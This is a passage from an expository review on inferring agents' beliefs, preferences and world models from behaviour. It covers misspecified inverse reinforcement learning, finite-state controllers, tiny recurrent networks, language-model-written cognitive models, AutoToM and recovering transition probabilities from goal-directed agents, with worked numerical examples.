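But its main conclusion still held. Networks given each participant's identity predicted 81.9% of choices in short games and 75.9% in long ones. The standard model, fitted to each person, had almost the same gap of about six percentage points. The extra variability in long games remained even with more flexible models, which is good evidence that at least some of it is random. A misspecified model can therefore show correctly when noise increases even if it misestimates how much there is.

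### Wrong preferences from a wrong model of planning

A modelling error is more serious when it changes what the agent appears to want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studies agents with false beliefs and agents whose plans change as a temptation gets closer. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

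Their inconsistent agents multiply the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. If the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, their discounted values are 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so the agent sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café meal, still two steps away, only 3.33. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change and ends up with a doughnut, while a "sophisticated" agent does and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

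Evans and colleagues gave their program three walks by the same agent. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and one ended at a café by the longer route. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The program that allowed for time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café.

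Neither figure strongly supports the café. The 95% range for the human judges was 47% to 61%, which includes an even split, and the agent was fictional, so there was no real preference to check against. The experiment does show how much the conclusion depends on the candidates, since the same three walks favour doughnuts under one set of assumptions and slightly favour the café under another.

False beliefs can also explain an agent's behaviour. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the agent may have gone that way because it wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. In another experiment, people who didn't know what the agent believed often gave explanations of this kind. An observer who assumes that the agent knows which shops are open can't consider such explanations.

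### How small an error can do harm?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far the usual decision rules can be from the truth before the inferred rewards become unreliable. If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, any error in that assumption can make the inferred rewards unreliable. An observer who assumes the softmax rule will still infer rewards with the right best policy, as long as the agent takes its best actions most often in every situation, whatever the exact probabilities.

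The inattentive rat meets this condition because it usually takes the better arm. An observer who knew its beliefs and fitted only its preferences would correctly infer that it wants the reward but underestimate how much. The agent that keeps giving in to doughnuts violates the condition because, close to the shop, it usually takes the action that is worse by its long-term preferences.

Under any of the standard rules, a small error in the discount factor, or in the assumption about how actions change the world, can lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper shows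 that if either assumption is even slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that small errors would have small effects.

The explanation uses an environment with three places, to which we add example numbers. An agent can go straight from the start to the goal for a reward of 1, or go through a middle place for a reward of 0. It multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each further step, but the observer thinks this factor is 0.91. Suppose the observer infers a reward of 182 for reaching the middle place and −200 for going on to the goal. With a factor of 0.91, the detour is worth 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0, less than the direct route's 1, so these rewards explain the agent's behaviour perfectly. With the agent's real factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 182 − 0.9 × 200 = 2, more than the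 direct route, so a system that used the inferred rewards to help the agent would wrongly send it through the middle place.

This is a worst case. Few observers would infer rewards of 182 and −200 when 0 and 0 explain the behaviour equally well, and a prior that favours small rewards would rule them out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad pair of reward functions can break their guarantee, and that restricting the possible rewards may restore it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021, in which misspecified models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced those errors. Improving a model by hand is therefore worthwhile, even though Skalse and Abate think every model of human behaviour will be somewhat misspecified outside very narrow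 domains.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder result for an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or acts more or less randomly than the observer assumes. If some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the inferred rewards work about as well in new environments as the expert does. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because such a reward function may not exist when the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong.

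### The gap on large datasets

Researchers can measure how much hand-written models miss by comparing them with flexible models on datasets large enough to train both. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for choices between two gambles. The team collected decisions on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest previous dataset.

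In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth Σ u(x)p, where u(x) is the subjective value of a payoff x and p is its probability. Prospect theory also replaces p with a subjective weight w(p). Economists and psychologists have proposed many formulas for u and w. Peterson and colleagues kept the structure of each theory but used neural networks to find the best functions. The table shows how often each model predicted which gamble most people would choose.

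| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and w | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The learned functions looked much like those that theorists had proposed, but predicted better than any of them. The remaining 2.5-point gap between prospect theory with these functions and the unconstrained network comes from the theory's structure, since the functions were already as good as the data allowed. Prospect theory values each gamble separately, but how people valued one gamble depended on what the other offered.

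Some of the 2.5 points may not reflect human choice in general. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* examines the dataset, which came from online workers. An earlier dataset, made for a modelling competition, came from 446 people in university laboratories, who faced 150 problems. A network trained on one group can learn patterns of choice that the other group doesn't share.

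Later studies found similar gaps in other tasks. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games and found that a deep network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. Oh and Gobet describe a 2023 study in which Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million people playing four-in-a-row. The researchers used the networks to find systematic failures in a hand-written model of how players search for good moves. They couldn't have found these failures from the raw data alone.

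All of these are games and gambles with fixed rules, and the players can see nearly everything relevant. Experts leave out structure even in these settings, which they have studied for decades. The gap would be larger for a person going about an ordinary day, but these examples don't measure how much larger.

### The case for hand-written models

Hand-written models need much less data than unconstrained networks. Of the models that Peterson and colleagues tested, BEAST, which psychologists had designed by hand, predicted choices best when the data covered only as many problems as earlier experiments had used. The unconstrained network overtook it only with much more data. Few experimenters have data on thousands of problems, and someone studying one patient or one monkey may never have it.

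Hand-written models are easier to read, and they can be almost as accurate as the best network. Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories, which chooses between two value functions and two probability functions depending on the gambles on offer, was only 0.66 points less accurate than the unconstrained network. One of its value functions gives losses more weight than gains, a pattern psychologists had described long before. The network was useful to the researchers, who designed the mixture by hand after looking at where the older theories failed.

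Expert knowledge can help even when data are plentiful. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model built from established principles of psychology. CORE stores associations in layers of memory, records only what it failed to predict, and forgets at a rate that depends on the context. Binz and Schulz chose these principles by hand and fitted 452,608 numerical weights to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. On new sessions, CORE's average negative log-likelihood per choice (lower is better) was 0.44, compared with 0.55 for a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) of matched configuration and 0.65 for Centaur. The Transformer is the fairer comparison because Centaur was trained on an earlier collection of experiments.

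When CORE generated its own choices, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies. It had trouble with some signs of planning, which is unsurprising because it has no mechanism for planning. Binz and Schulz say that its principles are interpretable but its computations are not. CORE is good evidence that constraints from psychology improve prediction, but it doesn't provide a readable list of what a person believes and wants.

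Constraints can also settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Hahn and colleagues could recover people's priors only because they limited the loss function to one unknown number. In a simple case from Skalse and Abate, the agent gets a reward for only one kind of step. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best, so a wrong value does no harm. But the restriction has to be correct. If the agent also cares about something else, the observer will attribute all of the agent's behaviour to the one reward the model allows.

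## Can the form of the model be found automatically?

Programs can find parts of a model's form automatically, but those tested on recorded behaviour mostly produce models of how an agent's choices depend on its past, not of what it believes or wants.

### Two meanings of structure learning

Structure learning means finding a model's variables and the connections between them, as well as its numerical parameters. Researchers use the term for two problems. In the first, an agent learns the structure of its surroundings, as when a rat discovers that a cue is reliable in the morning but misleading in the afternoon. In the second, an observer tries to find the structure of the agent's model, including whether the rat distinguishes mornings from afternoons.

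In their 2020 paper, Da Costa and colleagues suggest that a biologically plausible way of finding an agent's model might also explain how animals develop their models, and that studying how evolution selected animals with good models could improve data analysis. But the best model structure for the maze need not be the one the rat uses, since a rat that ignores the time of day has a model simpler than the maze.

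The problems also differ because the observer has to discover certain innate preferences that the agent does not. In Da Costa and colleagues' account, an agent keeps these preferences, such as a body temperature of about 37°C, even as it revises its model of the world.

### When to add a state

Bayesian model expansion is the counterpart of the model reduction described earlier. It adds a component, such as a hidden state, to a model only if the gain in accuracy outweighs any increase in complexity. An agent or an observer can apply this rule.

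The earlier rat followed the cue on its first 17 trials and went against it on the last three. The simple model, with one unknown probability of following the cue, has an evidence of 1/23,940. The observer could add a second state, which the rat enters at some point in the session and doesn't leave, with its own unknown probability of following the cue. If all 19 possible switching points are equally plausible, the evidence rises by a factor of 26, to about 1/936. If the three deviations had instead come on trials 5, 10 and 15, the larger model would have had slightly less than half the evidence of the simple one, so the observer should not add the state.

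Da Costa and colleagues point out that a larger model is not always more complex in the relevant sense, because many estimates may each stay close to their priors where a single estimate would have to move far from its prior. Suppose the effects of several parameters add up, and each parameter has a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore changes in uncertainty, moving an estimate away from its prior adds complexity equal to half the squared distance. Moving one estimate by 4 therefore adds 8 nats, while moving four estimates by 1 each has the same total effect and adds only 2 nats.

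An observer can use this rule to judge a proposed state but still has to think of the state first. The simulated agents mentioned in the previous section avoid this difficulty by keeping spare hidden states for anything unfamiliar. They can later merge similar concepts and reuse the freed states.

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues extend these ideas into a research plan for artificial agents. An agent would infer its hidden states, its parameters and the network connecting them. To make the search manageable, they propose building in some core knowledge about the world. As evidence that parts of the plan work, they cite AXIOM, an active inference system that builds models of objects and masters arcade games within 10,000 steps, far less experience than deep reinforcement learning needs. In 2020, Da Costa and colleagues had written that nobody had yet described all the mechanisms by which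 animals learn structure.

These advances help an agent learn a model of its world. AXIOM learns how a game works rather than how a player thinks, and neither paper has an example that uses expansion to find the model behind an animal's or a person's recorded choices. The closest case in the earlier sections is the study of drivers by Wei and colleagues. Their program learned what the hidden states meant, but the researchers fixed the number of states at 30.

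### Finite-state controllers

Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, work directly on the observer's problem. They describe an agent as a finite-state controller, a small set of internal states with rules for acting and moving between states. For example, a mouse that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure needs only two states. It chooses left in one state and right in the other, and changes state after a failure.

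A controller has three parts. ρ(m) is the probability of starting in internal state m, π(a | m) is the probability of taking action a in that state, and g(m′ | m, a, y) is the probability of moving to state m′ after taking action a and observing y. The likelihood of a sequence of actions is

P(a₀…a_T | y₀…y_T) = Σ ρ(m₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | mₜ) g(mₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ, yₜ)

The sum runs over every possible sequence of internal states because the observer cannot see those states. As with the earlier likelihoods, the observer does not need a model of how the environment produces the observations.

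The search for the best controller can stop at a local peak, as in the earlier methods. Nicoletti and Celani therefore use a swarm of controllers that start with random parameters. Each controller's parameters move partly in their previous direction, partly towards the best values it has found so far, and partly towards the best its neighbours have found. At first, all the controllers are neighbours. The neighbourhoods then shrink so that groups can explore different regions, and grow again at the end so that all the controllers share the best result. The program also makes random changes to the best parameters and keeps those that improve the fit. In some cases, this method did better than both expectation–maximisation and gradient descent, though Nicoletti and Celani don't claim that it is generally better.

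They first tested it on three simulated agents. One added up the digits it received and chose action A if the total was even and B if it was odd. From 50 sequences of 100 steps, the program found a controller with three states that fitted the actions as well as possible. One state was for the random first move and the other two were for even and odd totals. The agent's counter could grow without limit, but its behaviour depended only on whether the total was even or odd.

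The second agent moved along a corridor seven tiles long. It had to remember the first signal it received, ignore the misleading signals along the way, and use the first to decide whether to turn up or down at the end. The program needed 1,000 sequences to find an exact controller, which had five states. The third agent imitated a bacterium looking for the source of a chemical, and chose its next move by comparing its last two observations. From 250 sequences of 100 steps, the program found four states, one for each possible pair of observations. However, other controllers would have behaved exactly the same way, so even a perfect fit did not identify only one set of internal rules.

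The observer still chooses M, the number of states. Nicoletti and Celani fitted controllers of different sizes and looked for the point where adding states stopped improving predictions. With A actions and Y observations, a controller has M(1 + A + MAY) parameters, and the M²AY term soon accounts for most of them. A controller with four states, two actions and two observations needs 76 parameters, but one with ten states, ten actions and ten observations would need 10,110. This restricts the method to tasks with few actions and observations, unless the observer first groups them into broader categories.

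### What the controllers showed about rats and mice

In the rat experiment, an animal heard clicks from its left and right for up to a second and then had to go to the side with more clicks. Nicoletti and Celani used about 4,500 trials from three rats, half for fitting and half for validation. They divided time into steps of 1/40 second and specified in advance that some states were for listening and others for choosing. A separate analysis, which introduced the task gradually, recovered the split between listening and choosing states from the data.

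Controllers with two or three states could not keep track of the clicks. With four states, two of them for listening, the predictions improved sharply. Each click moved the simulated rat to the listening state for that side with probability ε ≈ 0.21, if it was not there already. If φ is the probability of going right minus the probability of going left, a click changes it as follows:

φ′ = (1 − ε)φ + εy

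where y is 1 for a click on the right and −1 for one on the left. Recent clicks therefore count for more. After five clicks on the right followed by five on the left, this rat would go left with probability 0.74, although the totals are equal.

Adding a fifth state between the two listening states improved the fit further. With this state, a few contrary clicks are less likely to change the rat's choice. Nicoletti and Celani show that this controller is equivalent to a leaky competing accumulator, an existing model in which evidence for each option fades over time and suppresses the evidence for the other.

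The mice chose between two ports, one of which gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%. After each trial, the ports had a 2% chance of swapping probabilities. There were 159 sequences of choices, 126 for fitting and 33 for validation, and this time the researchers imposed no structure. Predictions improved up to four states and then levelled off. The four states formed a line, with a strong preference for the left port at one end and for the right port at the other. Rewards moved the simulated mouse towards an end of the line, and failures moved it towards the middle, where it was more willing to try the other port.

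The four-state controller closely reproduced how often the mice chose the better port and how quickly they switched after a swap. Several kinds of hidden Markov model did not, because in those models an animal's past choices don't affect its internal state. This is good evidence that a model of these mice needs a memory of their own actions, but a hand-written Bayesian learner, which also has such a memory, might predict their behaviour equally well.

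### Is a controller a generative model?

A controller can generate actions, but it is the observer's model of the agent, not the agent's own generative model as active inference defines one. It does not assign probabilities to observations, represent how actions change the world, or contain preferences.

The two are related, however. A Bayesian agent also has an internal state, its belief, which it updates after each action and observation. Nicoletti and Celani regard a controller's states as a generalisation of such beliefs. A mouse that knows the true probabilities in the port task and has had a long run of rewards on the left is 97% sure that the left port is better. Its confidence falls to 89% after one failure there, to 65% after a second, and to 33% after a third, when it should switch. These beliefs also move along a line, so a few states could approximate them.

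A mouse with no beliefs about the ports could produce the same pattern if rewards strengthened its habit of going left and failures weakened it. Like the copying models discussed earlier, a controller has no separate settings for how thirsty the mouse is and how sure it is of finding water.

### Very small neural networks

A recurrent neural network also carries an internal state from one choice to the next, but as continuous numbers instead of a few separate states. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks with as few as one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people. Each unit holds one number that changes as the subject makes choices and receives rewards.

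Their animal data came from monkeys, rats and mice in three tasks with changing rewards. In the first, a reversal task, the better of two options changed without warning. The second, a two-stage task, was a simplified version of the two-step task described earlier. The third also changed which choice usually led where. Two units were enough to predict choices about as well as any network could in the first two tasks, and four were enough in the third. In every animal dataset, the best network beat all 30-plus hand-written models, including reinforcement learning and Bayesian models. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements were modest.

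This accuracy required more parameters and more data. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while a typical hand-written model has two to ten. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the hand-written models, and few people complete that many. The researchers therefore trained a large network on many subjects at once, then trained a small network to imitate its predictions for one subject. In the third animal task, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

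The same technique was used on three human tasks, each with 918 to 1,961 participants who did 150 to 200 trials per person. The best networks had 5 to 20 units, but networks with 2 to 4 units beat every hand-written model with the same number of changing variables. In simulations, the best network had the same number of variables as the agent that produced the choices.

With one unit, a researcher can plot the whole strategy on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the current preference, L = ln[P(first option)/P(second option)], and the vertical axis shows how much L changes after each combination of choice and reward. A Bayesian learner that knows exactly one option is good at a time treats a failure on the left like a success on the right, whereas a simple reinforcement learner only lowers its estimate of the left option. One monkey's graph looked more like the reinforcement learner's, because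 failures moved its preference towards indifference. This is indirect evidence about the monkey's model of the task, suggesting that it was not making full use of the fact that one option was good when the other was bad.

The networks also revealed patterns that the hand-written models had missed. When an option gave no reward, a monkey's estimate of its value drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a reinforcement learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network did. In the two-stage task, some animals became indifferent after a reward that followed an unusual transition, and this effect was stronger in animals that performed better.

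The researchers also analysed an artificial agent they had trained to maximise reward in a two-stage task. Earlier work had interpreted the behaviour of such agents as planning with a learned model of the transitions. The graphs looked more like Bayesian inference, with small deviations that depended on the agent's history.

Ji-An and colleagues mention disentangled recurrent networks, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2023, as an alternative for more complex behaviour. These networks contain information bottlenecks, which penalise them for passing on information that does little to improve their predictions. This encourages each variable to represent one thing, so researchers can interpret the variables separately. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, object that such networks often depend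 on constraints that researchers choose in advance, which limits what the networks can discover.

### Language models that write cognitive models

Researchers can search for a model that is readable from the start, instead of training a network and then interpreting it. According to *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), several groups now ask language models to write cognitive models as short programs, usually in Python, and then fit the programs to human or animal data. CogFunSearch (Castro et al., 2025) is an evolutionary search. A language model modifies existing programs, and the search favours those that give the observed choices a higher likelihood. In GeCCo (Rmus et al., 2025), a language model generates candidate models directly from a description of the task.

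Kwon, Seo and Lee point out that a program can fit well by using data it should not have when making a prediction. In Python, for example, position −1 in a list means the last item, so a program that looks up the trial before the first one gets the final trial instead. Their system, DisCo, runs several checks before fitting. It changes future data and rejects any program whose current predictions change, along with any program that reads the choice it is supposed to predict. A second component looks for parameters that hardly vary between people or are closely correlated with one another, and prompts the language model to simplify the program.

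The researchers tested DisCo on three human datasets. In the two-step task, 548 people each made 200 pairs of choices. In a learning task, 386 people chose among three options, one of which gave a reward 80% of the time until another became the best option. In a memory task, 1,358 people judged whether they had seen words before. Each search produced 200 candidate programs, and the researchers ran five searches from each starting point. The table gives the average BIC per person for people whose data the search did not use. Lower is better.

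| Task | Best hand-written baseline | DisCo, starting from a null model | DisCo, starting from that baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step planning | 255.22 | 240.54 | 221.32 |
| Learning | 76.06 | 70.64 | 74.49 |
| Memory | 61.81 | 51.95 | 56.03 |

DisCo's average score was better than the baseline's in every case, but its results depended on which model the search started from. Starting from the familiar model worked well in the planning task but poorly in the other two. In the learning task, at least one search that began with the hand-written model ended with a slightly worse score than that model. The baselines were also fairly weak, since the planning models were simplified versions of models from 2011. Ji-An and colleagues compared their networks with a much wider range of alternatives.

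When Kwon, Seo and Lee removed the checks, the programs tended to break the rules of the task, and their parameters were less consistently associated with separate measures of the same people's thinking. A program can therefore predict well without being a plausible account of how someone thinks. Even a plausible program may not contain a generative model. Many models of learning store only a value for each option, and a search that rewards predictive accuracy does not in itself favour replacing those values with beliefs about hidden states.

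*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recovering what people believed. It examines wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a person sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle and one person's wrong answer, and the model proposed changes to a few lines of the program. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it produced exactly that wrong answer.

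The method reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts. On the puzzles where the researchers could try every possible single-line change, more than 16 million in all, that exhaustive search reproduced only 25.8%. The recovered programs suggest that people often adopted a simpler rule than the correct one. On the set of puzzles with hand-written solutions, the recovered programs were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones, while programs that the same procedure produced from correct answers were only 5.2% shorter. About 21% of the reproduced errors came from rules that worked for some of the examples but not all. A further 1.7% came from rules that fitted every example, so those people may have reasoned correctly and found a different rule from the one the puzzle's designer intended.

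LeGris and colleagues found similar tendencies in the errors of large reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem before answering. How much these models simplified depended on their reasoning effort.

Each program in this study is a guess about what rule a person believed the puzzle followed. But the method gives no probabilities, and the typical reproduced error had two different programs that explained it. The test of each program is also weak, because the program has to match only one answer. LeGris and colleagues note that their programs describe the rule someone applied, not how the person arrived at it.

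### A new model for each question

AutoToM (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a program designed for theory of mind, the ability to infer people's mental states from their behaviour. It reads a description of what someone did and answers a question such as what the person believed. For each question, it builds an explicit model of beliefs and goals. A language model proposes the relevant variables and their possible values, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program then combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

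It starts with a small model of the most recent moment and scores it by

U = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, which is higher when the answer is less certain, |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each one. If the score is too low, the program tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or one person's beliefs about another. If the score is still too low, it includes an earlier moment.

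In one example, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her noticing. She then starts arranging them for a customer. The first model contained her observation and belief but not her goal or action. It gave a 50% probability that she believed the roses were fresh, so H was 0.693 and the score, after subtracting 0.04 for two mental variables, was −0.733. This was below the threshold of −0.693, so the program added her goal and action. If the larger model raised that probability to 90%, for instance, the score would rise to −0.385 and the program would stop.

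On five benchmarks, AutoToM answered an average of 80.93% of questions correctly, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o, the language model it used internally. Models whose variables the researchers specified by hand scored 82.68%, so automatic selection reduced accuracy only slightly. A version that always used a POMDP did well on stories that suited one but poorly on others. The final version of *AutoToM* reports that the method also outperformed large reasoning models and gave confidence estimates similar to people's.

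Other systems have since scored higher. Wizwand's *theory of mind reasoning*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists UserHarness at 98.5% on MMToM-QA and 95.89% on MuMA-ToM, where AutoToM's first version scored 75.5% and 81.44%. Language models used alone have also improved. A LessWrong post, *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a test that requires correct answers to every version of a question. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 and three other recent models scored above 60, and people scored 87.5. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer mental states as events unfold, without human-labelled examples.

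AutoToM's scoring rule has a weakness that these benchmarks may not reveal. It favours models that give a confident answer, whereas model evidence favours models that make the observed behaviour probable. A model in which Kavya always knows the true state of the roses would give the confident answer that she thought they were damaged, so it would score highly despite being wrong. AutoToM also takes its probabilities from the language model's general knowledge about people rather than fitting them to anyone's behaviour, so it is better suited to inferring what a typical person would believe than to finding out how a particular person's assumptions differ.

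### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data used | What a researcher can read | Does it recover beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state controller | About 4,500 trials from three rats, or 159 sequences from mice | A diagram of a few internal states | Only through interpretation |
| Very small recurrent network | 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, or about 350 with help from other subjects' data | Graphs of how preferences change | Only through interpretation |
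| DisCo | 90 to 200 trials per person, from hundreds of people | A short program | Only if the program contains them |
| Edited ARC programs | One wrong answer and a correct program | The rule a person may have applied | Yes, but without probabilities |
| AutoToM | One described situation | A network of named mental variables | Yes, using a language model's probabilities |

None of these methods yet does everything Da Costa and colleagues wanted. The controllers and small networks fit a particular agent's behaviour closely, but a researcher has to work out what their internal states mean. AutoToM names beliefs and goals, but chooses them from a short list and doesn't fit them to the agent. DisCo produces readable models from ordinary amounts of human data, although it relies on the language model to suggest the right kind of structure.

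Researchers could combine these methods. Ji-An and colleagues used a network to find a pattern and then tested it in an explicit model of learning. Researchers could do the same with the mice by fitting a Bayesian learner, estimating its assumptions about how often the ports swap, and checking whether it predicts the mice's choices as well as the four-state controller does. If it did, they would have an estimate of what the mice assumed in addition to a prediction of what the mice would do.

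## Does behaviour in known tasks predict behaviour in new ones?

Behaviour in known tasks can show how an agent expects its environment to respond when it pursues new goals, but often doesn't show what the agent will do after the environment changes. How much it shows depends heavily on whether the observer can choose the agent's goals. Most observers in the earlier sections could only watch, and an agent's behaviour in a single task is consistent with many possible models.

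### Finding a probability by changing the goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They also show how an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices in the form of transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other.

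Suppose a robot can pull a lever, and each pull opens a hatch with probability 0.3. The observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the hatch open at most k times in ten pulls, or raise its right arm and then have the hatch open more than k times. The robot's only real decision is which arm to raise, and it should choose the arm whose outcome is more probable.

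| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Right arm |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right arm |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right arm |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left arm |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left arm |

The observer raises k one step at a time until the robot switches arms, at k = 3. The switch marks the median number of openings, which is always close to the average, the number of pulls times the probability. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from k and divide by the number of pulls, so the estimate is 2.5/10, or 0.25. With 100 pulls, the robot would switch at k = 30 and the estimate would be 0.295. The observer only needs to see the robot's first move for each goal. Repeating this procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities.

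An agent with one fixed goal reveals much less. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for a single reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. That is about 46 bits for an environment with 20 states and five actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities.

### How accurate is the estimate?

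Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues describe an agent's competence with two numbers. The failure rate δ means that the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence for which this holds. Each pull of the lever counts as two sub-goals and the first move as one, so ten pulls have a depth of 21. If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

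√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.071. If the agent achieves its goals only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9), the limit rises to 0.224, but it falls back to 0.071 if the agent keeps that rate at a depth of 1,001. An agent that achieves very long goals at even a tenth of the best possible rate must therefore know its environment well. These limits are worst cases, and the actual error can be smaller. A perfect agent with 50 pulls and P = 0.5 would switch at k = 25, which gives an estimate of 0.49, an error of 0.01.

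The method is less informative about rare events. If the hatch opens on 1% of pulls, a perfect agent with 50 pulls should bet that it will never open, just as it would if the hatch were welded shut. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited competence don't have to learn about improbable transitions.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't have to learn any transition probabilities. A robot with two levers and one pull to open the hatch needs to know only which lever is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour of this kind is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for each transition probability.

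### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171, for the least experienced agents and the shortest goals, to 0.031, for the most experienced agents and long goals. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The error still fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate, so the method appears to tolerate more failure than the proof allows.

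The test was also favourable because each agent planned with an explicit model learned from experience, although the recovery program had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model that is known to exist. The claim that agents without an explicit model must also acquire the knowledge such a model contains depends on the proof.

Longer goals eventually stopped helping. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the error was 0.157 at a depth of 50 and 0.155 at a depth of 600. The program had probably already recovered the agents' own models, which were inaccurate because the agents had seen so little.

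### Recovering a mistaken model

The theorem recovers facts about the world because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the world. Richens and colleagues also give a version that recovers the agent's own model, even if that model is wrong. This version instead assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its model. The questions and the limit on the error are the same in both versions.

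A robot that wrongly thinks the hatch opens half the time would switch arms at k = 5, and the observer would estimate its belief as 0.45. The observer can compare this estimate with how often the hatch really opens. This version assumes that the agent has a model, but its assumptions are weaker than those of decision theory's representation theorems, which require an agent to rank all its possible actions.

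Setting the goal also removes much of the confusion between beliefs and preferences, provided the agent pursues that goal. If the robot dislikes raising its left arm, it will switch too late, and the observer will overestimate how many openings it expects. The observer could detect this by exchanging the roles of the two arms, because the robot would then switch too early.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see the state

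Many agents choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents if their failure rate is below one half. The method needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin over every offer still achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices are uninformative. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent with 50 attempts, the error could be as large as 0.11 instead of 0.071.

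Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The observer could ask the robot to bet either that the hatch will open on the next pull or that it will stay shut for the next s pulls. The hatch has a 0.3 probability of opening on the next pull, a 0.343 probability of staying shut for three pulls, and a 0.240 probability of staying shut for four. The robot therefore bets on the hatch staying shut when s = 3 and on it opening when s = 4. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. The original goals with ten pulls would only place it between 0.26 and 0.36.

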